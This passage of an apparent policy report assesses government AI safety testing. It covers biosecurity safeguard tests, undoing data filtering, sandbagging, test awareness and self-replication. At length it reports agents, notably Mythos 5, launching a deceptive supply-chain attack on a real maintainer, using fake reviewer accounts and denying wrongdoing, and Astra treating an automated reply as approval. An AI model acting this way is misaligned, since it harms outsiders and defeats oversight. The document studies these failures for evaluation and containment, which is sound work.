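A more recent case shows why testers should examine each layer of protection separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model before its release on 17 November. SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. The full product refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening. But when OpenAI switched off the external classifiers, the model itself rarely refused, unlike earlier models. On 6 November OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every request even without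 the classifiers.

SecureBio is a non-profit, so this work doesn't always require a government. SecureBio also found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities compared with earlier models, with no clear jump.

### Secret knowledge and missing evidence

Governments' greatest advantage is in judging whether an answer is dangerous. AISI warns that its jailbreak results don't show whether the information a model gives is accurate or could be used by a novice. To find out, testers need people who know how past weapons programmes succeeded or failed, and much of that knowledge is secret. AISI's staff include weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, according to The Indian Express.

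In a parallel case from nuclear security, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and government laboratories on a classifier to detect nuclear misuse in conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says that the company already uses the classifier on real conversations and that early data suggest it works well. Anthropic could build the software, but it needed the government's help to decide which conversations should cause concern.

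Governments also have specialist laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the US nuclear weapons complex, announced in 2024 that it would work with OpenAI to measure how AI might help non-experts with biological threats. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab that will work with its defence science laboratory and its health security agency. It will begin by detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, not by testing AI models. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in computing, model credits and support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). If ministers later asked the lab to judge those companies' models, it would have an obvious conflict of interest.

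Secrecy makes the government's evidence hard to check. AISI sensibly withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, which could help an attacker. But it has also said little about its laboratory studies. It reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, five people succeeded without AI, and heavier use of AI didn't clearly predict success at growing cells. AISI may have good evidence that its tasks or models were different, but it hasn't published enough for readers to judge.

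As a result, the public has a registered plan and full statistics for the most reassuring laboratory result, but only two sentences about a more worrying one. For the latter, AISI could publish the number of participants, the success rates and the uncertainty without revealing the task. An independent scientist with a security clearance could check the rest.

### Models anyone can download

For open-weight models, the uplift they provide without safeguards matters much more than the results of safeguard tests, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its protections. RAND tested several such models and found that their abilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". The developer also can't ban users or repair weaknesses in copies already downloaded.

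AISI's report cites outside estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Strong safeguards on the leading closed models could therefore keep a new ability out of most people's reach for about that long, giving governments time to prepare.

Safeguards also inconvenience legitimate researchers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) describes putting a question about preparing clinical samples to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered, and a molecular biologist gave their best answers 85%, against 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This was only one question, marked by the person who wrote it, but it shows why testers should count wrongful refusals as well as successful attacks, since a safeguard achieves less than its refusal rate suggests if it drives biologists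 to unprotected models.

One possible protection for open models is to remove dangerous material from their training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this for AISI on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but had little effect on their other abilities. The effect on viral tasks was stronger in larger models. But further training on the removed data restored the ability, and the computing time for this cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

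The result matters because specialised biological models usually have open weights, and some developers have cited filtering as a reason that releasing them is safe, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). An attacker would still need suitable data and the skill to use it. Developers could keep the most dangerous tools private and choose who may use them, but that might not work for long either. The institute has begun testing whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited published information.

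## Testing for loss of control without causing harm

Tests for weapons misuse assume a user who wants to do harm, and testers know roughly what that user would ask for. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. An agent could do harm while working on an innocent task, so testers have to guess what it might do and what would lead it to do so.

### Why this risk is harder to assess

Experts disagree about the threat, and some also distrust the tests. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional man's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to switch the AI off. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options one by one. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, complained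 that it is easy to steer a model towards a result that makes headlines. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said he wanted to educate people about what the risks look like.

AISI partly agreed with the critics. In July 2025 it reported that many tests for *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its operators' wishes, relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. It compared them with 1970s studies in which researchers, excited by the idea of talking to apes, misread chimpanzees' use of sign language. But a badly designed test can miss a danger as easily as exaggerate it, so the criticism is a reason to run better experiments but is weak evidence about how large the danger is.

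There is also no agreed pass mark. Testers can compare a hacking score with a human expert's, but they have no similar yardstick for how often an agent may take a forbidden action. Even if a model behaves well in all of 500 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, because the 95% upper confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A company that gave the model a million similar tasks a day could then see about 6,000 failures a day.

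Finally, testers have to allow for models that recognise a test. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Tests could understate misbehaviour, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often behaved better when it recognised a test, or overstate it, since a model that believes its targets are fake may attack them more freely.

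### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it could copy itself to another computer or stop its operators from shutting it down. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says that tendency tests, which the institute calls alignment evaluations, have to determine whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance. A model that could copy itself but never tries is much less worrying than one that tries whenever a task gets difficult.

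AISI's main capability test in this area is RepliBench, which measures self-replication. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests split the job into parts, such as obtaining computing power, copying the model's weights and keeping the copy running. A model that had to complete four stages in a row, and succeeded at each 60% of the time, would complete all four only about 13% of the time, so a 60% success rate on separate parts doesn't mean a 60% chance of escaping.

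AISI saw these abilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the models showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The figures predate every model released in 2026, so they probably understate what current models can do. A low score on a self-replication test is also less reassuring than it used to be, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which is known as *sandbagging*. OpenAI admits that if Astra tried to do this covertly, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably.

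Tendency tests give the model an ordinary job and an opportunity to misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the Claude models often refused to help with the research. The AI Security Institute later tested Mythos Preview, which carried on with sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6.

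Small changes in wording can greatly alter the result of a tendency test. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo explained the harm false data could cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. A tendency therefore depends partly on the situation, and a tester who has tried one version of a scenario can't be confident about how the model will behave in another.

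### The runs of 25 to 28 July 2026

In late July 2026, AISI got evidence about models' tendencies from a test it had designed to measure their capability. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, it ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. It gave the agents live internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none. These percentages are rough because the runs weren't independent. One Mythos 5 agent published its account details and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

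One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, it at first ruled out one method of attack because that method would cause real-world harm. But it then found coincidental matches between the work of two real software developers and details of the simulated network, and mistook the developers for part of the exercise. It attempted a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent submitted a change containing hidden malware to a real project and made it look like an ordinary bug fix.

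The agent then pressured the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. It used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code, and it sent the developers deceptive emails. When another GitHub user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied any wrongdoing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says it then replaced the malware with a new version and claimed to have fixed an honest mistake. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which kept it from doing damage.

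GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less personal. It registered accounts with six internet service companies and put a malicious server online to attack the machine it had been told to break into, but the attack failed for a technical reason.

AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun as early as 25 July, and AISI was not monitoring what the agents did during the test. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

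AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so none of them escaped from their test environment. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because that had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This explains part of the behaviour, but agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

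AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, the same day a second testing organisation reported similar cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Obsolete praised the 35-page technical report but asked why AISI was running such a test without better monitoring four days after OpenAI had disclosed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. This is a fair criticism. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

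### Why Mythos 5 carried on

AISI published its analysis of the causes on 23 October. The full account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), tests whether the agent was simply mistaken about who was real.

An agent on a long task can't process its whole history at once, so its software periodically condenses the history into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts to it, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI model simulating responses from the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

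When questioned after about four facts had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, which would have reassured a tester who only questioned it. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run, even with 16 added facts. They then inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the best explanation is *motivated reasoning*, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it carry on. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless,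 some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion.

The explanation is still tentative. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its actions, and AISI says it would need further experiments and details of the training process to identify the cause, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The experiments also covered only hacking tests.

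Other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic separately replayed the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

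Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack in AISI's replays, but its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the model being better at spotting tests. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trustworthy.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

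Before Astra's release in September, AISI tested whether it would attempt attacks like those in July, this time with no real targets within reach. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented scenarios, each run five times. In a typical scenario, the agent had to solve a difficult hacking challenge, its earlier attempts had failed, and it seemed to have internet access. Other AI models simulated every website and person it contacted. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of what the agent did.

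According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody had suggested such an attack to Astra. It invented identities and sometimes submitted harmless changes first to win a developer's trust.

Astra often asked for permission, which neither of the older models did. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, it asked in 82% of runs. The test software always sent the same automatic reply, telling it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was automated. When the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks on outsiders in these scenarios fell from 26 of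 50 runs to 4 of 49.

#### What the 29.2% predicts

AISI had an AI model write the scenarios and told it which kinds of situation were likely to bring out the behaviour, so we can't assume that Astra would attack somebody in 29.2% of ordinary conversations, or even of ordinary hacking tests. To predict how often attacks would happen in ordinary use, we would also need to know how often users put Astra in situations like these and how often its safeguards fail. If one real task in 10,000 resembled AISI's scenarios and safeguards stopped 90% of attacks, Astra would complete about three attacks per million tasks. Nobody knows either number, so the real rate could be far higher or lower.

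The results of other tests show how much the rate depends on the situation.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hard hacking challenges, published 28 September | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
| AISI, earlier figures, no rule about internet use | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | Not reported |
| AISI, earlier figures, internet use forbidden | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | Not reported |
| OpenAI, simulated internal coding tasks | 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks | 73 serious flags |
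| Apollo, falsified data labels | 17 of 10,000 runs | 36 of 100 runs |

Gooding took the earlier AISI figures and the counts of flags from OpenAI's account of its own and outside testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI's test ranks them the other way round. Both results could be right, because OpenAI's simulation used the everyday work of its own staff, while AISI used challenges the agent had already failed several times. A model could be more careful than its predecessor in routine work but less careful when it is stuck.

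Some of the difference in AISI's test may also reflect ability. Runs often ended because the agent couldn't create a fake account, and a more skilful model would get past that step more often even if both models were equally willing to attack.

The results are also less certain because Astra may have known it was in a simulation. It often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes it correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked because it knew nobody would be hurt, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in July, Mythos 5 convinced itself that nobody would be hurt when the people were real. AISI therefore recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, which seems right as long as models can be confidently wrong about this.

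The 29.2% figure is most useful to the institutes because the scenarios imitate their tests. An institute that gives a model like Astra a near-impossible hacking challenge and an open internet connection should expect it to attack outsiders fairly often.

### Containing a dangerous test

AISI announced several changes after the July incident, and on 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, which they previously allowed by default on cyber ranges. AISI is also building finer network controls into those ranges, as it had already done for its other evaluations, and introducing monitors that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. Staff will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

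*Isolation* comes first because it works whatever the model does. If an agent needs software from the internet, testers can put copies inside the test environment or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. They also need to consider what the agent can learn. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent in a *sandbox*, an environment sealed off from other systems. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent with that information could more easily recognise a test or deceive the staff.

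Clear instructions are easy to write, and AISI's results with Astra show that they prevent many attacks. But they can't replace isolation, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after reading a warning not to.

A monitor should judge what an agent does and give little weight to its explanation. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an automated monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the AISI attack immediately. Both claims could be true, since they concern different incidents, but the first is a good reason not to rely on a single monitor.

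Stopping rules, which tell staff when to end a run, work best if an institute writes them before the test. Otherwise, a researcher who has spent weeks preparing a run may decide to let it go on a little longer. One rule could end a run automatically as soon as the agent tries to open an account with an outside company or send a message to a person. In July, such a rule would have stopped the worst run before the agent contacted the maintainer. OpenAI now monitors its internal Astra agents for misbehaviour and alerts people who can halt the work. A person may still react too late to stop a message, so the network needs to block the most harmful actions automatically.

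After an incident, the people at risk need to know quickly. AISI notified GitHub before it published its report, helped remove what the agents had left behind and contacted others affected. A maintainer deciding whether to accept malicious code needs a warning within hours, even if the institute doesn't yet understand what happened. The institute should also tell the model's developer, since other testers may be about to run the model under the same conditions.

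An institute then has to find out whether the same thing has happened before. AISI had searched about 40,000 past transcripts by the time it disclosed the incident, and it asked METR for an independent review. Transcripts of an attack contain details about the victims, so AISI and Anthropic agreed that only a few researchers could read them in full.

AISI's cyber tests later in the year show why isolation matters even for careful testers. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran all its tests on a new range called Zero Energy with the internet off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the simulated network too easily. The mistake made the results harder to interpret. But because the internet was off, it put no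 outsiders at risk, whereas configuration mistakes in July had helped push agents towards real people.

### How much realism to give up

AISI had a sensible reason for leaving internet access on, since an agent without a real attacker's tools may score too low. Simulated websites also contain errors, and a model that detects them may change its behaviour. Souly and colleagues gave their simulator extra tools to reduce these errors and let it go back and repair any mistake the model detected. Astra still found a fault in a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors.

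The July runs are arguably better evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves than any simulation could be, because the people and the website were real. But no gain in realism justifies running such a test deliberately. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and AISI had no barrier of its own that would have prevented harm if the maintainer had accepted the code.

Isolation weakens capability tests relatively little, provided that testers supply the right tools, but it weakens tendency tests more. The best source of realistic evidence about tendencies is probably real work that a developer monitors closely, since that work is happening anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic saw the model's most concerning behaviour only after its own staff began using it. The think tank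 concludes that testing before release remains necessary, but that developers should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring.

Developers can also search the records they already have. After its own incidents, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The search put nobody at risk, but a Claude model may accept the same faulty reasoning as the model it is checking. An institute could repeat part of the search with a different model, but only if the developer shares the transcripts.

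## Turning test results into decisions

AISI and the US centre can't give developers orders, so their test results matter only if somebody chooses to act on them. An institute can report a result privately to the developer, publish it, take it to ministers or security agencies, or use it to write a technical standard. Some governments can also issue legal orders.

| Route | Example | What changed | What didn't change |
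|---|---|---|---|
| **Private report** | AISI's reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | OpenAI changed its product, its monitoring and how it enforced its rules | OpenAI decided which fixes were enough |
| **Published report** | AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ministers wrote to businesses within days | Businesses had no new duties |
| **Advice to ministers** | AISI's letter of 29 November 2026 | The Prime Minister set up a Cabinet committee and called for an international agreement | Developers had no new duties |
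| **Advice through a security agency** | AISI's test on the Zero Energy range, December 2026 | The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to redo old risk assessments | The models stayed on sale |
| **Technical standard** | NIST's practices for incidents involving agents, October 2026 | Developers got common definitions of an incident and a near-miss | Developers could ignore them |
| **Legal order** | US export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic took both models off the global market for several weeks | No public rule explains when the government would do this again |

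Private reports have the best-documented effects, because OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that they changed their safeguards after government testers broke them. But they leave the decision to the company. In June, a peer complained that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 despite AISI's findings. The peer may have been right, but outsiders can't check without seeing what AISI told the company.

### The Mythos Preview findings and the letter to businesses

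On 15 April 2026, within three days of AISI publishing its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, two ministers sent British business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had tested before. They asked companies to discuss cyber security at their next board meeting, get certified in basic cyber security through a government-backed scheme, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The head of the NCSC published a similar appeal in the Financial Times, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

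Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview was dangerous and withheld it from the public before AISI gave its assessment. But some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, and ministers who repeated its claims would have been advertising its product. AISI gave them a second opinion from testers who had no product to sell.

The ministers simplified AISI's findings and made them sound more alarming. They wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, and it covered only the length of certain hacking tasks. A four-month doubling time means eightfold growth in a year, while 4.7 months means less than sixfold. The ministers may have had a newer estimate. They also left out AISI's warning that it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. These simplifications didn't make their advice to businesses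 wrong, but they would matter more if ministers used the same figures to set a budget or write a law.

The letter set no target for how many companies should act, so it is hard to tell whether it worked. The government was slow to do its part. Kendall and Jarvis promised a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly", but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gave the plan's publication date as 9 December, almost eight months later. At the growth rate the ministers gave, AI's hacking ability would have nearly quadrupled in that time.

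### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's second major warning of the year was about AI systems that help build their successors. De Zoete and Burnikell sent it to Andy Burnham in a four-page letter on 29 November. The next day, Burnham discussed it with the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and asked AISI to publish it.

The letter's evidence begins with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research, though Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model without people. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing almost six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.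 At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

If this trend continues, an AI system could eventually design a better one, which could then design an even better one, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that automated research could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027.

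They also saw a danger in partial automation. Once agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking. Any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Governments might learn about such problems late, because developers increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

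De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

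AISI's directors described themselves as "highly uncertain" about the conclusion. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Burnham kept the words "highly uncertain" when he read the conclusion to MPs. But according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, he also told them "We're at the tipping point", which sounds much more definite.

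#### How much comes from the developers

All the figures above on AI research come from Anthropic or OpenAI. AISI could decide which to use and how to interpret them, but it couldn't measure the companies' internal research by testing finished models.

The OpenAI figures are especially hard to interpret. Six days of agent work may yield less than six days of progress, since a researcher may throw most of it away. Customer prices also probably overstate what the agents cost OpenAI to run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures because research has many bottlenecks. It adds that people still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

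*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports mixed figures that OpenAI released in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

The companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate their progress. Anthropic had listed its shares two weeks before AISI's letter, and investors like to hear about rapid progress. But the same figures strengthen the case for limits on AI development, which both companies were calling for and which would cost them money. AISI has reason to worry about this even if it doesn't suspect anyone of lying, because companies choose what to count and can change their methods from month to month.

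Some outside evidence supports the letter, including METR's heavily redacted study of faster progress at Anthropic. METR also tests publicly available models for abilities useful in AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Tests of public models can't show how much faster a company's own research is going, but they make it less likely that the companies invented the trend.

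The letter's judgement is therefore independent, but its data on AI research are much less so. The doubts it raises about safety techniques are better supported, because AISI has tested developers' safeguards itself. To check the research figures, AISI would need the underlying records, such as a random sample of tasks for its own staff to rate.

#### Burnham's response

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and aims to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. He wants people to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts to check how developers manage those risks. He also wants AI to do good and to be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

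It is hard to know how much of this was due to AISI. The letter arrived days after a cyber-attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had helped to carry out. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November. 10 Downing Street mentions another £500 million for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences, but that money came from the earlier Budget.

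Burnham asked developers to be transparent and to work with the AI Security Institute (AISI) on new standards, but he didn't announce a law requiring this. De Zoete and Burnikell had promised draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. At present each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether it keeps to its own limits. AISI had already published its view of the most urgent technical practices in October, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

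Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, thinks Britain should go further and make transparency a condition of operating there (ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). That would give AISI's standards some force, though Britain could lose access to models whose developers preferred to sell elsewhere.

### Advice through a security agency

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no attack route deliberately built in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had spent five months building the test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, but one run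 took just over five hours and cost about $50.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that the Prime Minister saw the findings before publication. The NCSC, which had helped review the network's security design, published its own advice alongside AISI's results. It told organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It also advised them to disconnect anything that didn't need the internet and to practise responding to an attack.

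Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, admitted that none of these steps was new but said they were newly urgent. He also cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, since nobody was defending the simulated network. Help Net Security notes that AISI listed other differences from a real company, such as the lack of cloud services and real users. The ministers' April letter would have been better with similar caveats.

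AISI has been slower to help Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee wanted evidence from it for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. In September, the committee complained in a letter published by UK Parliament that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request to meet, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The delay may just have been poor administration, but AISI has a stronger reason to answer ministers first because it depends on them for its money and legal status.

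### Standards and legal orders

The Trump administration is leaving most of the work on standards to the companies. The six signatories of the White House accord have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have board committees review their compliance by then. The deadlines will make it easier to see whether a company has done nothing, but the companies still choose their own auditors.

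Legal orders act faster and more forcefully than standards, but they can be blunt. The June export controls on Anthropic's models also cut off people who used the models legitimately. There is no public evidence that the US centre discovered the weakness that reportedly prompted the controls, or that the EU AI Office has used its own power to recall a model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the US government to be able to pause the development of a dangerous model. He has also asked Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train new ones, The Business Times reports. The ban would address the danger in AISI's November letter more directly than any measure Burnham announced, because testers would have that time to find problems before a model could affect its successor. But to enforce it, a regulator would need to see how developers use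 their models internally.

### The end of American publication

In late 2024 the American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, joined AISI in publishing tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 2026 its best-known public assessments were of Chinese models. That summer the White House told it to stop publishing assessments.

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre from the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It instead issued a statement that President Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. The statement didn't explain why the centre had stopped publishing.

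Security is a better argument for editing reports than for withholding them. A report that ranks models by hacking ability could help criminals choose one, but AISI publishes similar results and leaves out the details that would help an attacker.

The halt matters most for open models. The centre can still tell OpenAI about a flaw in an unreleased OpenAI model, but if it finds a flaw in a Chinese model that anyone can download, a public report may be the only way to warn the people who already have copies.

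IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and developers directly. This would strengthen its private advice, but it wouldn't bring back public reports unless Congress also required them.

### Do the institutes make AI safer?

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in December 2025 that AISI was helping to find and fix weaknesses in models before they came into wide use. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the announcement that quotes him, also states that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

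To judge Narayan's claim, we need to ask who else would have found the problems. Anthropic had already found the ones in Mythos Preview. Testers outside government can also find weak safeguards, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's clearest addition to public knowledge is probably its September study of GPT-6 Astra, which complicated OpenAI's claim that the model was better aligned than its predecessor.

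AISI's tests can also create danger, as its July incident showed, and that belongs on the other side of the account.

There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying a release because of a finding by AISI or the US centre. Developers have altered their safeguards before and after release, which is a benefit. But GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published the Zero Energy results. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that AISI's results led to the stricter safeguards.

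Anthropic delayed training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safety measures. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, two days after his conversation with Burnham. He presented it as Anthropic's own decision, and OpenAI had already made similar delays, which are both reasons not to credit AISI or the Prime Minister. The delay does show that a developer can slow down when it wants to.

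Government testing can also give people false assurance. In September the Cabinet Office responded to concern about the model Anthropic had withheld by pointing to AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). It said only that AISI had tested Astra, but many listeners would have assumed that Astra had passed. Less than three weeks later, AISI published its finding that Astra often attacked outsiders in simulation.

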